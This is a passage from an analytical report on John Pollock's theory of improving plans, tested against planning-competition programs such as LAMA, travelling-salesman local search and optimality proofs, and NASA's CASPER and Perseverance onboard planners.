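If the deadline is fixed, the best program runs only the best procedure that will finish in time. If the deadline is uncertain, it may be just as good to start with a quick procedure and then try a slower one. Running the quick procedure first gives the sorter an early answer but delays the better answer from the slower one, and in this example the two effects cancel out. Once the designers have chosen a program, the sorter never has to decide how long to compute.

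But the designers also have limited time and computing power. They can compare every program for the mail sorter but not for chess, so telling them to use the bounded-optimal program is often no more helpful than telling an agent to follow the best universal plan. Which program is bounded-optimal also depends on the environments the designers expect. A program with the best average score in slow Tileworlds may do badly in fast ones.

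Still, designers can use maximising expected value as the standard for judging programs without finding the best program. They can run two programs on the same machine in the same environments and see which does better, as the Tileworld experimenters did with bold, cautious and adaptive agents. The standard applies even if the better program does not itself maximise anything.

### What Pollock's rule leaves out

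Pollock's rule determines which changes an agent should accept, but not how long it should search for them. Suppose an agent finds 100 changes that would each add 1 to the value of its master plan, and that finding and evaluating each one takes time worth 2. Every change satisfies the rule, so the agent makes them all. It gains 100 from the changes but uses time worth 200 to find and evaluate them.

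The agent was right to accept each change, because rejecting it would not have recovered the time already spent. Its mistake was to keep searching. Rosie made the same mistake when she spent more time deciding whether to repair the old tube than the repair was worth. The example therefore doesn't refute Pollock's rule as a test of changes, but it shows that an agent can follow the rule perfectly and still do worse than if it had stopped searching.

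Pollock could reply that his agent acts while its planning loop runs, so a robot with a spare processor might look for improvements while losing almost nothing. This is a good reply for a vehicle on a long, quiet road. But processor time spent improving tomorrow's deliveries can't be used to decide what to do at the next junction, and the vehicle may pass a turning before working out that it should take it.

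A better reply is to apply the rule to thinking itself, as the truck could when deciding whether to look for another fuel station. But that means calculating the value of a computation, which restarts the regress unless the agent has a quick estimate or a settled policy for deciding when to think. Pollock's theory can include either, but his rule doesn't supply one.

Filters also conflict with one natural reading of Pollock's advice to keep looking for improvements, because an agent with a filter never evaluates some changes that would have positive marginal expected value. Pollock needn't object, since he leaves open how an agent selects the changes it considers. But then two agents could both follow his rule while one reconsidered its plans at every step and the other only after finishing them. In the Tileworld with slow planning, one would do much better than the other.

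## Programs for tasks and routes: a workable plan first, then better ones

No published program implements Pollock's whole theory, but computer scientists have spent decades measuring programs that find a workable plan and then improve it. Two kinds of problem are especially useful here because researchers have also tried to find the best possible answers to them: the planning tasks set in an international competition, and the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places.

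In both kinds of problem, the program starts with a complete description of the actions it can take, the cost assigned to each and the goal it must achieve. Pollock accepted that closed problems like these can have well-defined best plans, so a program that finds one doesn't refute him. But his theory also assumes that an agent can usually find a workable plan without much trouble and get good results by improving it, and these problems test both assumptions.

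### What the planning competition rewards

The International Planning Competition began in 1998. In its classical tracks, nothing is uncertain, and a program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. As Coles, Coles and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Overview of the International Planning Competition*, programs in the optimal track must find a plan of minimum cost. In the satisficing track, they must find as good a plan as they can, not necessarily the best, and in the agile track they must find a plan as quickly as possible. There has also been a cost-bounded track, in which the plan must be below a given cost.

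The track names are misleading for readers of Simon, because his threshold rule fits the cost-bounded track, where any plan under the cost limit is good enough. The satisficing track is closer to Pollock's rule, because a program that has found a plan gains by using the rest of its time to find one with a lower cost.

The satisficing track also compares each program's plan with the best plan known to the organisers. The program's score on a task is the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own. For example, if the best known plan costs 40 and the program's plan costs 50, the program scores 0.8. A program that finds no plan scores 0.

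### Delivering packages

*On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) studied how difficult several of the competition's tasks were. In one group of tasks, called Logistics, trucks move packages within cities and planes move them between cities. Helmert proved that a program can always find some plan in polynomial time, but that deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is NP-complete, even with only one vehicle.

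Suppose a single truck can carry any number of packages and drive directly between any two places. A workable plan is then easy to find, because the truck can deliver the packages one at a time, driving to each one, loading it, driving to its destination and unloading it. This takes at most four actions per package, or 4,000 for 1,000 packages. Every plan must include loading and unloading each package, which takes 2,000 actions, so the simple plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

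A shorter plan has to use fewer drives. Suppose the truck starts at a depot with one package for each of three places, A, B and C. One more package has to go from A to B, one from B to C and one from C to A. Loading and unloading all six takes 12 actions. The last three deliveries form a circle, so the truck has to visit at least one place twice. It can visit A, B, C and then A again, which takes four drives and brings the total to 16 actions, the minimum.

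With hundreds of places, there may be many overlapping circles. The program must then find the smallest set of places that breaks every circle if the truck visits them twice. This is a well-known NP-complete problem, and Helmert uses it to prove that finding the shortest plan is hard. His results for other tasks from the competition show that the two difficulties don't always differ:

| Task | Finding some plan | Finding a plan within a length limit |
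|---|---|---|
| Gripper, a very simple transport task | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Logistics | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Grid, with locked doors and keys | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Lift with ordinary passengers | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Lift with priority passengers and restricted floors | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Mystery, deliveries with limited fuel | NP-complete | NP-complete |

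*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* reports that for many tasks, deciding whether any plan exists is easy, but deciding whether one exists within a length limit is NP-complete.

Limited fuel makes even a workable plan hard to find. In Mystery, each place has a stock of fuel, and a vehicle uses one unit when it leaves. If every place has one unit and needs a delivery from the depot, the program must find a route on which the truck never returns to a place it has left, and a wrong turn can strand it. Helmert observes that programs using local search, which move step by step towards whatever looks better, did very well on tasks where only the shortest plan was hard to find, but ran into dead ends where any plan was hard to find.

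This is partly a problem for Pollock, whose agent needs a first plan before it can improve anything. But the competition treats a plan that delivers 99 packages out of 100 as a failure, while his agent would count it as a good start. An agent that is allowed to deliver only some of the packages can easily start with a plan to deliver one. However, each delivery uses fuel that the agent may need for the others, so it could still end up with a poor plan that small changes don't improve.

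These results, like those for Markov decision problems, concern only the worst case. A later, specialised method finds optimal plans for the largest Logistics tasks from the 1998 and 2000 competitions.

### How LAMA improves its plans

LAMA, which won the satisficing track in 2008, is an anytime planner, which means it produces a usable plan early and better ones if it has more time. Richter and Westphal (2014), who built it, describe its two stages in *The LAMA Planner*.

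In the first stage, LAMA tries to reach the goal as quickly as possible. It keeps a list of situations it could bring about and explores the one that looks closest to the goal. It estimates closeness partly by counting how many landmarks remain. Landmarks are conditions that every successful plan must satisfy at some point. For example, a package going to another city by plane must be at the airport and later on board. LAMA combines this count with an estimate from an older program, FF.

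Once it has a plan, LAMA starts again from the beginning and looks for a cheaper one. It now ranks each situation by

f = w × h + g

where g is the cost of getting there, h is the estimated cost of going on to the goal, and w is a weight of at least 1. Suppose one partial plan has cost 10 so far and seems to need 2 more, while another has cost 4 and seems to need 6 more. With a weight of 5, they score 20 and 34, so LAMA continues with the first, which is nearer the goal. With a weight of 1, they score 12 and 10, so it continues with the second, which promises a cheaper plan overall. LAMA lowers the weight from one search to the next, so it gradually gives up speed for quality. It also uses the cost of its best plan to discard partial plans that can't beat it.

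Each search therefore works like threshold satisficing, with the cost of the previous plan as the threshold. The series of searches works like Pollock's rule, since LAMA replaces its plan whenever it finds a better one. If a search exhausts every possibility without finding a lower-cost plan, LAMA has shown that its last plan is optimal, so the same program can also maximise.

Starting again from the beginning helps LAMA avoid getting stuck. When a search reaches the goal, most of the situations it has listed to explore next are close to that goal. Continuing from there would mainly try to improve the end of the plan, even though the mistake may have come at the start. Richter and Westphal give the example of a robot on a grid that first finds a route of cost 6 by turning left. Continuing the search leads to another route of cost 6 that also begins on the left, while a fresh search soon finds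 a route of cost 5 that begins on the right.

Richter and Westphal tested LAMA on the 270 tasks of the 2008 competition, allowing 30 minutes for each. It solved 252. Its first plans scored 182 points in total and its final plans 227, raising the average score on a solved task from 0.72 to 0.90. LAMA would have scored 183 if it had stopped after 18 seconds on each task and 218 if it had stopped after three minutes, so the last 27 minutes added only 9 points.

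Their tests also showed that seeking a low-cost plan from the start can lead to fewer solved tasks and sometimes to costlier plans. Without landmarks, a version of LAMA that ignored costs while searching solved 254 tasks, while one that estimated only costs solved 224. On 30 tasks about lifts, the first version solved all of them and the second solved 15. On those 15, the cost-based version's final plans had costs about 51 per cent higher on average. Across all the tasks that both versions solved, the cost-based version's first plans had costs about 12 per cent lower, but repeated searching reduced this advantage to 1 per cent. With landmarks, the cost-based version solved 249 tasks, so the results also depend on how the search is guided. Still, they support Pollock's advice to find a workable plan first and improve it later.

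### Fifteen years of competition

LAMA was still hard to beat in 2023, when the competition's organisers ran it as a baseline. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that the joint winners of the satisficing track, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron, scored 71.86 and 71.79. LAMA scored 68.76, which would have put it fourth. In the agile track, a version of LAMA that stopped at its first plan scored 40.28, slightly more than the 40.25 scored by the official winner, DecStar.

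In the optimal track, the winner, Ragnarok, solved 77 tasks and a blind-search baseline solved 50. We can't tell from these numbers how much easier it is to find a workable plan, because the satisficing and agile tracks shared a set of tasks and the optimal track used a different set. One set of tasks was based on the logic puzzle Slitherlink. Each puzzle has a single solution, so every plan is optimal and a program can't save effort by settling for a worse one. No program in the satisficing track scored more than 6 points on these puzzles, while the best programs scored over 19 on the quantum computing tasks.

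To find out whether planners had really improved, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, ran 29 programs from past competitions on modern computers. They used the same tasks for all of them, drawn from 42 domains, and counted how many each program solved in 30 minutes:

| Program | Year | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
| LAMA, first version | 2008 | 644 |
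| LAMA, second version | 2011 | 781 |
| Mercury | 2014 | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

Levitron solved 22 per cent more tasks than the later version of LAMA. Saarplan and Levitron are portfolios, which combine several planners, and this helps because different planners fail on different tasks. For example, System R, from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in a domain where almost no other program solved more than 20. Lequen and colleagues counted any plan as a success, however poor, so their results measure progress in finding workable plans, not in improving them.

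LAMA also remains a standard for comparison outside the competition. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares it with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which were asked to write complete plans for competition tasks. For tasks with numerical quantities, the International Planning Competition (2026) kept the division into optimal, satisficing and agile tracks. Satisficing is also used for agents facing uncertainty. In *Satisficing Strategies for Resource-Limited Policy Search in Dynamic Environments*, Dolgov and Durfee (2002) search for a satisfactory policy because they consider the optimal one infeasible to compute.

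### Improving a route two links at a time

The travelling salesman problem is a simpler test of improvement, because finding a workable plan takes no effort. If a road connects every pair of places, a traveller can visit them in any order and return to the start, so the only difficulty is finding a short tour.

The simplest method of improving a tour, 2-opt, dates from 1958. The program removes two links from the tour and reconnects the pieces in the other possible way if that makes the tour shorter. Suppose four places lie at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4, so that each diagonal is 5. A tour that uses both diagonals and the two short sides has length 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16. Replacing the diagonals with the two long sides shortens it to 14. The program repeats such exchanges until none of them shortens the tour.

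Each search for an improvement is short, because a tour of 1,000 places allows only 498,500 exchanges, although the number of possible tours has more than 2,500 digits. *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP* (Englert, Röglin and Vöcking, 2023) reports that on realistic maps 2-opt usually ends within a few per cent of the shortest tour, and that it needs far fewer than n² exchanges for n places. Pollock's theory needs results of this kind, in which a program that makes only small changes, and accepts each one because it is an improvement, ends up close to the best plan.

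But 2-opt is not guaranteed to finish quickly. Englert and colleagues constructed maps on which it can make an exponential number of exchanges, each of which shortens the tour. Each map is a chain of small groups of places, and the tour can take a longer or a shorter route through each group. Whenever the tour switches from the longer route to the shorter one in one group, the exchanges return the next group to its longer route twice. The first group therefore switches to its shorter route once, the second twice, the third four times, and so on. With 1,600 places, 2-opt can make about 2 × 10³¹ exchanges before it stops.

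A program can't always avoid such a long sequence by choosing its exchanges more cleverly. *Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) proves that for some problems and starting tours, every possible sequence of improving exchanges is exponentially long.

These cases require a very precise arrangement. Englert and colleagues also proved that if each place on a map moves slightly at random, the expected number of exchanges is polynomial, even if an opponent chose the original map, so an agent is unlikely to meet the bad cases by accident. 2-opt also always has a complete tour, so an agent can interrupt it at any time and use that tour.

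### Accepting a loss to escape a trap

A more common problem is that 2-opt stops at a tour that no single exchange can improve, although a much shorter tour exists. In the worst case, the ratio of such a tour's length to the shortest tour's length can grow without limit as the number of places increases, even on a flat map. Englert and colleagues report that the expected ratio stays below a constant when the places are scattered at random.

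Manthey and van Rhijn (2024), in *Counting Locally Optimal Tours in the TSP*, proved that the expected number of these possible traps in a random problem with n places is at most proportional to 1.2098ⁿ × √(n!). This is a tiny share of all tours, whose number grows roughly like n!, but there could still be an enormous number of traps.

One remedy is to exchange more links at a time, which lets the program escape some traps but makes each search longer. Another is to accept changes that temporarily make the tour longer. Simulated annealing, which often uses 2-opt exchanges, does this at random. It accepts an exchange that adds d to the length with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. An exchange that adds 10 is accepted about 37 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. The program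 therefore accepts longer tours often at first and rarely later. Tabu search instead makes the best exchange it can find, even if the tour gets longer, and temporarily forbids the program to undo it.

Both methods are compatible with Pollock's rule. The rule lets an agent adopt only changes with positive marginal expected value, but the agent can explore a worse plan without adopting it. A program can keep its best tour ready for use while it makes a second tour worse and then better. If the second tour becomes shorter than the first, the program can replace the first in a single change that satisfies the rule. Similarly, an agent stuck with one trip for both gold and silver could consider the worse plan of taking only the gold, then discover that adding a separate trip for the silver gives a better plan than the original.

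So the methods that escape traps are compatible with Pollock's rule. They are ways of finding changes for the agent to consider, a step he left open. Two programs that adopt only shorter tours can get very different results depending on how they search. It is uncertain how far this applies to other kinds of planning. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), who compare local improvement, annealing, tabu search and other methods in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, call the problem a "perhaps atypical domain".

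### Proving that a tour is the shortest

The travelling salesman problem also gives defenders of maximising their strongest evidence. In March 2025, researchers finished proving that they had found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. According to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, this was the largest problem based on a road map that anyone had solved. Researchers solved a larger problem, with 85,900 cities, in 2006, but it did not come from a road map.

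The proof works by finding a lower limit on the length of every tour. Suppose there are six stops, three in each of two towns. Walking between stops takes 1 minute within a town and 10 minutes from one town to the other. Every tour uses two links at each stop, so it has six links and must take at least 6 minutes. This limit is too low because two separate circuits, one in each town, also use two links at each stop. A single tour must cross between the towns at least twice, which raises the limit to 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 minutes. A 24-minute tour exists, so it must be the shortest, and there is no need to check all 60 possible tours.

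For larger problems, a program called Concorde does the same with linear programming. It assigns each link a number from 0 to 1, fractions included, and finds the assignment with the lowest total time that satisfies the current requirements. If the result isn't a tour, Concorde adds requirements that every real tour satisfies, which raises the limit. When this stops working well, it splits the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain link and tours that don't. The optimality proof for the greasy blocks puzzle used the same kind of limit.

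The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares the work required for five large tours. The computing times are rough estimates of how long a single processor core would have needed:

| Tour | Year solved | Smaller problems in the final search | Computing time | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 historic sites in the US | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
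| 49,687 pubs in the UK | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 40,426 shops in Japan | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

The Korean problem had just over twice as many stops as the Japanese one but took about the same computing time. The researchers had put more effort into raising the limit before dividing the problem, though they admit they may have been lucky with this example. Much smaller problems are easy. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer found the shortest walk to 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds. A delivery robot with a few hundred stops might therefore have no reason to settle for less than the best route.

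### Finding the best tour and knowing that it is best

Proving that a plan is best can take much longer than finding it, as the Korean tour also shows. Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, received the table of walking times on 10 December 2024. Within an hour, his program LKH, which uses local improvement, had found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he combined 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, which was less than 0.1 per cent shorter. This was the shortest possible tour, but proving it took until March.

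In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, Hansson and Mayer (2013) point out that a program which guarantees the shortest path must both find it and verify that no shorter one exists, and that the verification typically takes exponential time. They compare choosing a program to a general choosing between two colonels, one who can produce a brilliant plan in three days and one who can produce a riskier plan in three hours. If both plans were already on his desk, the general would choose the brilliant one. But he has to choose a colonel, and if he is short of time, he should choose the faster one.

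They conclude, paradoxically, that if an agent counts computing time against a solution, verifying that the solution is best makes it worse. An agent that searched only along the right path would have the best solution overall but wouldn't know it, because it would have examined no alternatives. The argument is sound if verification has no use except to confirm a choice the agent would have made anyway. For someone who only wanted to visit the bars, 44 years of computing time brought no improvement.

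However, a limit can be useful even when it doesn't prove that a plan is the best possible. Suppose an agent has a tour of 1,010 minutes and knows that no tour can take less than 1,000. Searching further can save at most 10 minutes, so if the search would delay the agent by 15 minutes, it should set off. This helps the agent decide when to stop, which Pollock's rule leaves open, without knowing the best tour or the probability of finding a better one.

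Helsgaun and his colleagues were also confident before they had a proof. Three independent runs of his method had produced tours of the same length by 14 December, and a similar result for the Japanese shops had turned out to be optimal. They had good reason to accept the tour and would have given it up if a shorter one had appeared, which is how Pollock thinks an agent should treat all its plans.

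### What closed problems can test

Despite the vast number of possible tours, researchers found the best one and proved that it was the best, as with the greasy blocks puzzle. So Pollock's claim that real agents can't find optimal plans has to rest mainly on the openness of their world, where they keep acquiring new information, goals and options. The Korean tour is the shortest according to a fixed table of estimated walking times, but during a walk of at least 178 days, some bars would close and some roads would change.

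Even then, the proof might keep some of its value. Suppose a new bar opens, and the walker can add it to the tour with a detour of 60 seconds. If walking directly between two bars never takes longer than going by way of a third, the shortest tour that includes the new bar can't be shorter than the old tour, because the walker could always leave the new bar out. The extended tour is therefore at most 60 seconds longer than the best one, and the walker can know this without another three months of computing. But if a new footbridge opens instead, it might make a much shorter tour possible. The old proof puts no limit on how much time the walker could save, because it assumed there was no such bridge.

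## Spacecraft and Mars rovers that revise their own plans

Pollock describes his planetary rover most fully in *The Need for an Epistemology*. The rover is driving around a mesa on Mars when a rock fall disables its solar panels and radio. It has to reach its lander on battery power before dark, because keeping warm overnight would drain the battery. During its week on the planet it has learned to recognise loose sand by its colour and texture, but the light is fading. Then it sees signs of a sandstorm. The lander may move to a canyon for shelter, and if the rover goes to the wrong place, it won't have enough power to reach the other.

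The rover judges that the lander is probably still at the landing site, goes there and survives. To calculate expected value, it would also have to consider its chance of completing each route. Suppose the lander has a 0.6 chance of being at the landing site and a 0.4 chance of being in the canyon, but the rover has a 0.5 chance of reaching the site and a 0.9 chance of reaching the canyon. Its chance of finding the lander is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it heads for the site and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 if it heads for the canyon. Pollock points out that the rover must learn some of these probabilities on Mars, because its designers would not know before the mission, for example, which colours of sand were soft.

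NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has flown two planners that do part of this, though no spacecraft has done all of it. One, CASPER, planned a satellite's work for more than a decade. The other has scheduled the Perseverance rover's activities since 2023. The comparison with Pollock's rule is this report's own. The planners' designers don't present them as tests of his theory, and he doesn't discuss them in *Against Optimality*.

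### How CASPER keeps its plan workable

Earlier spacecraft planners made a plan for a fixed period, waited while the spacecraft carried it out, and then made the next one. The planner on Deep Space One, a NASA probe, took about four hours to produce a three-day plan. Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000) point out in *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* that if something goes wrong, a spacecraft with such a planner may have to operate for a long time without a usable plan.

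CASPER always keeps a current plan. When a goal changes or a measurement differs from what the plan assumed, it works out how this affects the rest of the plan. If the plan would now break one of the spacecraft's limits, CASPER treats this as a conflict and tries to repair it.

*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of two observations that together need more power than the spacecraft has. CASPER could delete one of them or move it to another time. It chooses using weighted rules of thumb and then checks the plan again, because the change may have caused a new conflict, such as moving the observation to a time when the memory is full. CASPER deals with one conflict at a time until none are left. It is not allowed to change activities that are about to start, since the spacecraft might begin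 them before the repair is finished.

The 2000 paper reports a test on a simulated comet lander, which over about 80 hours had to drill for samples, heat them in ovens and send the results to an orbiter. Drilling times, power use and transmission rates varied at random, and each oven had a 50 per cent chance of failing. The test compared CASPER with a program that followed one fixed plan and another that stopped and replanned from scratch whenever an activity failed. Each program used either best-guess estimates of times and resources or more cautious ones.

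| Program | Estimates | Science goals achieved | Invalid commands | Seconds to correct the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | Best guess | 24.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| CASPER | Cautious | 15.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Replanning from scratch | Best guess | 16.9 | 22.1 | 17.1 |
| Replanning from scratch | Cautious | 10.6 | 13.8 | 23.1 |
| One fixed plan | Best guess | 2.7 | 61.3 | – |
| One fixed plan | Cautious | 1.7 | 48.2 | – |

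The figure of 24.7 is odd because the paper mentions only 24 initial goals, but the differences between the programs are much larger than this discrepancy. Chien and colleagues attribute the second program's missed goals to the time it spent replanning. CASPER also had the advantage of being able to repair its plan as soon as it predicted a problem, while its competitor waited for an activity to fail. Neither competitor looked for the best possible plan, so the test doesn't measure how far CASPER fell short of one.

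In an average run, CASPER received about 18,000 updates, mostly of the battery level, and only 86 of them caused conflicts. It could therefore leave its plan alone most of the time, like the bolder agents in Tileworld. But an agent that replans only when it finds a conflict can miss opportunities. If drilling finished early, there might be time for another sample, but CASPER wouldn't add one because there would be no conflict. Chien and colleagues were developing a separate method that would use spare planning time to look for such improvements.

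In this form, CASPER is closer to Simon's rule than to Pollock's. It treats any plan without conflicts as good enough and stops making repairs once it has one. Chien and colleagues call such a plan a "satisficing plan". Pollock's rule would justify most of the repairs, since a plan that is going to fail is usually worth less than a repaired one. But it would also justify improving a plan that has no conflicts.

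### Earth Observing-1

NASA launched the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) in November 2000 to test new cameras. JPL later uploaded a set of programs, including CASPER, which according to JPL ran from 2003 until NASA retired the satellite in spring 2017. By 2006 these programs were EO-1's main system for planning and control, according to *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006).

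The programs had to share about 4 million instructions per second, when an ordinary desktop computer could carry out 2 to 3 billion. In a typical week, the satellite made about 100 observations and 50 contacts with ground stations. A plan that included every step would have needed about 224 megabytes of memory, and CASPER was allowed 32. It therefore planned the week in outline and worked out individual steps only about six hours ahead, which took about 16 megabytes. Pollock had left this kind of planning, at several levels of detail, for future work.

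To save computing, the designers had CASPER track only a handful of resources, but it still needed tens of minutes to build a plan. Pollock's agent must detect interference between activities, and CASPER could do this only where the designers had foreseen it. A second program checked each command again before passing it on, and the satellite's own protection software could switch off an instrument that had been on for too long.

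CASPER also received new goals while in orbit. When EO-1 photographed a volcano such as Etna, another onboard program checked the image for fresh lava. If it found some, it sent CASPER the goal of photographing the volcano again. CASPER then tried to fit this into the plan, which meant finding the next pass over the volcano, pointing the satellite, and making sure there was enough power and memory. According to Tech Briefs, the system took about an hour to analyse an image and respond. This was fast enough for a volcano the satellite would pass over again later, but would be much too slow for a rover about to drive into loose sand.

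Sherwood and colleagues report that EO-1 captured over 100 times as many scientific events per megabyte sent to Earth. Much of this gain probably came from choosing which data to send, which doesn't require repairing a plan. Volcanic activity typically fills only 5 to 30 pixels of an image with more than 260,000, so the satellite could report an eruption with a thousandth of the data or less.

The new goals formed on board were also a small part of the satellite's work. EO-1 took 67,104 images. JPL counts 1,470 runs of the science scenarios, in which the software analysed its images, and 257 positive triggers. Another 5,971 images came from a network that let other satellites and ground sensors prompt observations. Most of the rest presumably showed targets people had requested.

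Estimates of the money saved vary. Sherwood and colleagues put it at 1 million dollars a year, while Steve Chien, who led the project, told the news site Space.com that annual costs had fallen from 3.6 million to 1.6 million dollars (*Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*). NASA Earth Observatory says the cost of an image fell from about 7,500 dollars to less than 600, and credits the sensor network and a scheduling tool. This figure isn't comparable with the annual ones, because the cost per image also falls when a satellite takes more images. Automation clearly saved a lot of work, since NASA says engineers had previously needed 67 steps to obtain one image. But none of these figures separates CASPER's savings from those due to the other changes.

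### Perseverance's onboard planner

The people who plan Perseverance's work on Mars can't predict exactly how long each activity will take or how cold the rover will be. When they gave every activity a fixed starting time, they had to allow for delays. If they set aside 60 minutes for an activity that took 40, the rover could spend the other 20 awake but idle. This wastes energy, because just being awake uses more power than the rover's generator supplies, and the rover has to sleep to recharge.

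Since 5 October 2023, the rover has managed this timing itself. The mission team sends it a file of mandatory and optional activities (JPL, 2022). The file also specifies when each activity may run and which others it depends on. The onboard planner decides when to do each one, when to sleep, and when to warm up the motors and instruments. The energy an activity needs can depend on the others, because two activities that use the same part of the rover can share the heating, just as two plans can share a truck.

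Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the planner schedules one activity at a time and, to save computing time, never undoes a placement during the same run. It can therefore get stuck like the agent with the gold and the silver. If 10 units of energy are left and the planner first places an activity that needs 6, it can't add either of two others that need 5 each, although it could have done both of them instead. When planning some sols (Martian days), the mission team therefore has to take into account the order in which the planner considers activities.

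The planner can revise the schedule when it runs again. It runs when a new plan takes effect, when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. It also runs when an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount. If the arm finishes 20 minutes early, the rover can bring the next activity forward. If it finishes late, the rover can postpone the next activity within the mission team's limits. The rover can also stop activities that run too long.

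Perseverance's designers avoided Pollock's problem of reasoning that never ends by giving the planner a finite list of activities and resources, and proved that every run would finish. They also developed a way to predict how long a run would take, so that the rover could adjust how far ahead to keep its schedule fixed. They decided that the benefit didn't justify the extra software and testing, and chose one fixed interval so that the rover wouldn't have to reason about its own planning time.

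*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the mission introduced the planner in stages. At first, the planner could change only the times of activities and had to keep them in order. In the second stage, it could also reorder activities, start drives earlier and add optional activities if there was enough time and energy. From October 2023 to early 2025, the mission recorded 159 anomalies, of which 25 involved the new system, including the tools on the ground. None made the team go back to fixed times.

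By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had made 10,688 scheduling runs (about 16 a sol) and completed 11,864 activities (about 18 a sol). In that time the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. One of them, from a rock called Cheyava Falls, may contain signs of ancient life. The planner was still the mission's standard method at that date.

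It is harder to say how much the planner has saved. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which 96 per cent of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the work the team had scheduled directly. He thinks the planner helped more by reducing the number of sols the rover had to spend recharging, but gives no figure for this or for the total energy saved.

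The rover can't always use the energy it saves, either. The cautious models used on Earth predict a lower battery level than the rover actually has, so the mission team plans too little work. The battery then fills up and the extra energy goes to waste. Waldram suggests more accurate models and more optional activities. An agent that could think of new activities could also use the extra energy on those, but Perseverance's planner can add only the activities in the file.

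The effect on the quality of the science is similarly uncertain. Chien says that measurements by SHERLOC, one of the rover's instruments, can benefit when the planner avoids heating it more than necessary. But Waldram reports that SHERLOC doesn't tolerate flexible heating well because its range of safe temperatures is so narrow. Both can be true, since starting the heating later may improve a measurement on one sol and cause trouble on another. Neither presentation includes a measurement of the overall effect.

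### How much of Pollock's rule the two planners follow

| Part of Pollock's theory | CASPER on EO-1 | Perseverance's planner |
|---|---|---|
| One plan that combines smaller ones | Yes | Yes |
| Continual revision | Yes, when goals or conditions change | Yes, after certain events and about every hour while awake |
| Test for a change | Does it remove a conflict? | Does the activity fit the time, energy and other limits? |
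| Explicit expected values | None described | None described |
| New goals | A few kinds, which designers specified | None beyond the activities people send |

Both planners support Pollock's claim that an agent can manage many activities by making small changes to one plan, and his assumption that it can often repair interference without planning again from scratch. Both worked this way for years on slow computers, although they had far fewer kinds of activity to consider than the agent Pollock had in mind.

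The biggest difference is in the test for accepting a change, because an activity can fit into the schedule without adding value. Suppose filming a dust devil is worth 2 and the rover has enough energy for it, but using that energy creates a 0.1 chance of losing a drive worth 50 the next day. The film fits into the schedule, but its marginal expected value is 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3. The mission team handles such risks with fixed margins, for example by not letting a drive take the battery below 40 per cent. A margin is easy to check, but it will sometimes prevent a drive that was worth the risk and sometimes allow an activity that wasn't.

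Perseverance's planner could have done a little more of this weighing. JPL included one feature that lets activities have preferred times and another that chooses between versions of an activity that use different amounts of energy or other resources. According to Waldram, the mission team never switched these features on, because they weren't useful enough to justify the work of testing them and preparing to use them. Being easy to test may matter more than a slightly better schedule when no one can go and repair the rover.

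In forming goals, EO-1 was more like Pollock's rover than it may appear from the table. Pollock's rover has general desires, which he describes as dispositions to form goals, and one of these leads it to seek shelter when it sees a storm. EO-1 had a similar disposition to photograph a volcano again when it saw fresh lava, but its designers had to decide in advance that lava was interesting and how EO-1 should respond. Pollock's rover can also learn of new dangers and change its plans to avoid them, which neither JPL planner does. Perseverance has other programs that steer it and choose some targets for its instruments, but its onboard planner only schedules what people have asked for.

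These missions provide little evidence about whether an agent should improve its plan in small steps or search for the best one. The nearest comparison comes from before both missions, when a JPL planner helped to command DATA-CHASER, a set of instruments on the space shuttle. CASPER's search methods developed from that planner. Compared with sequences made by hand, the planner reduced the work of preparing commands by 80 per cent and increased the amount of science by 40 per cent. Chien and colleagues explain that people had only about six hours to prepare a sequence, which wasn't long enough to optimise it. The result shows that a program that improves plans step by step can do much better than people who are short of time, but not how it would compare with an optimising program.

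JPL has also tried planning with explicit probabilities and values. Chien lists decision-theoretic planning among the methods in a prototype for a mission to land on Europa, a moon of Jupiter. A team tested the prototype on an Alaskan glacier in 2022. The mission is still a concept, so this kind of planner lacks the years of use on spacecraft that the other two have.

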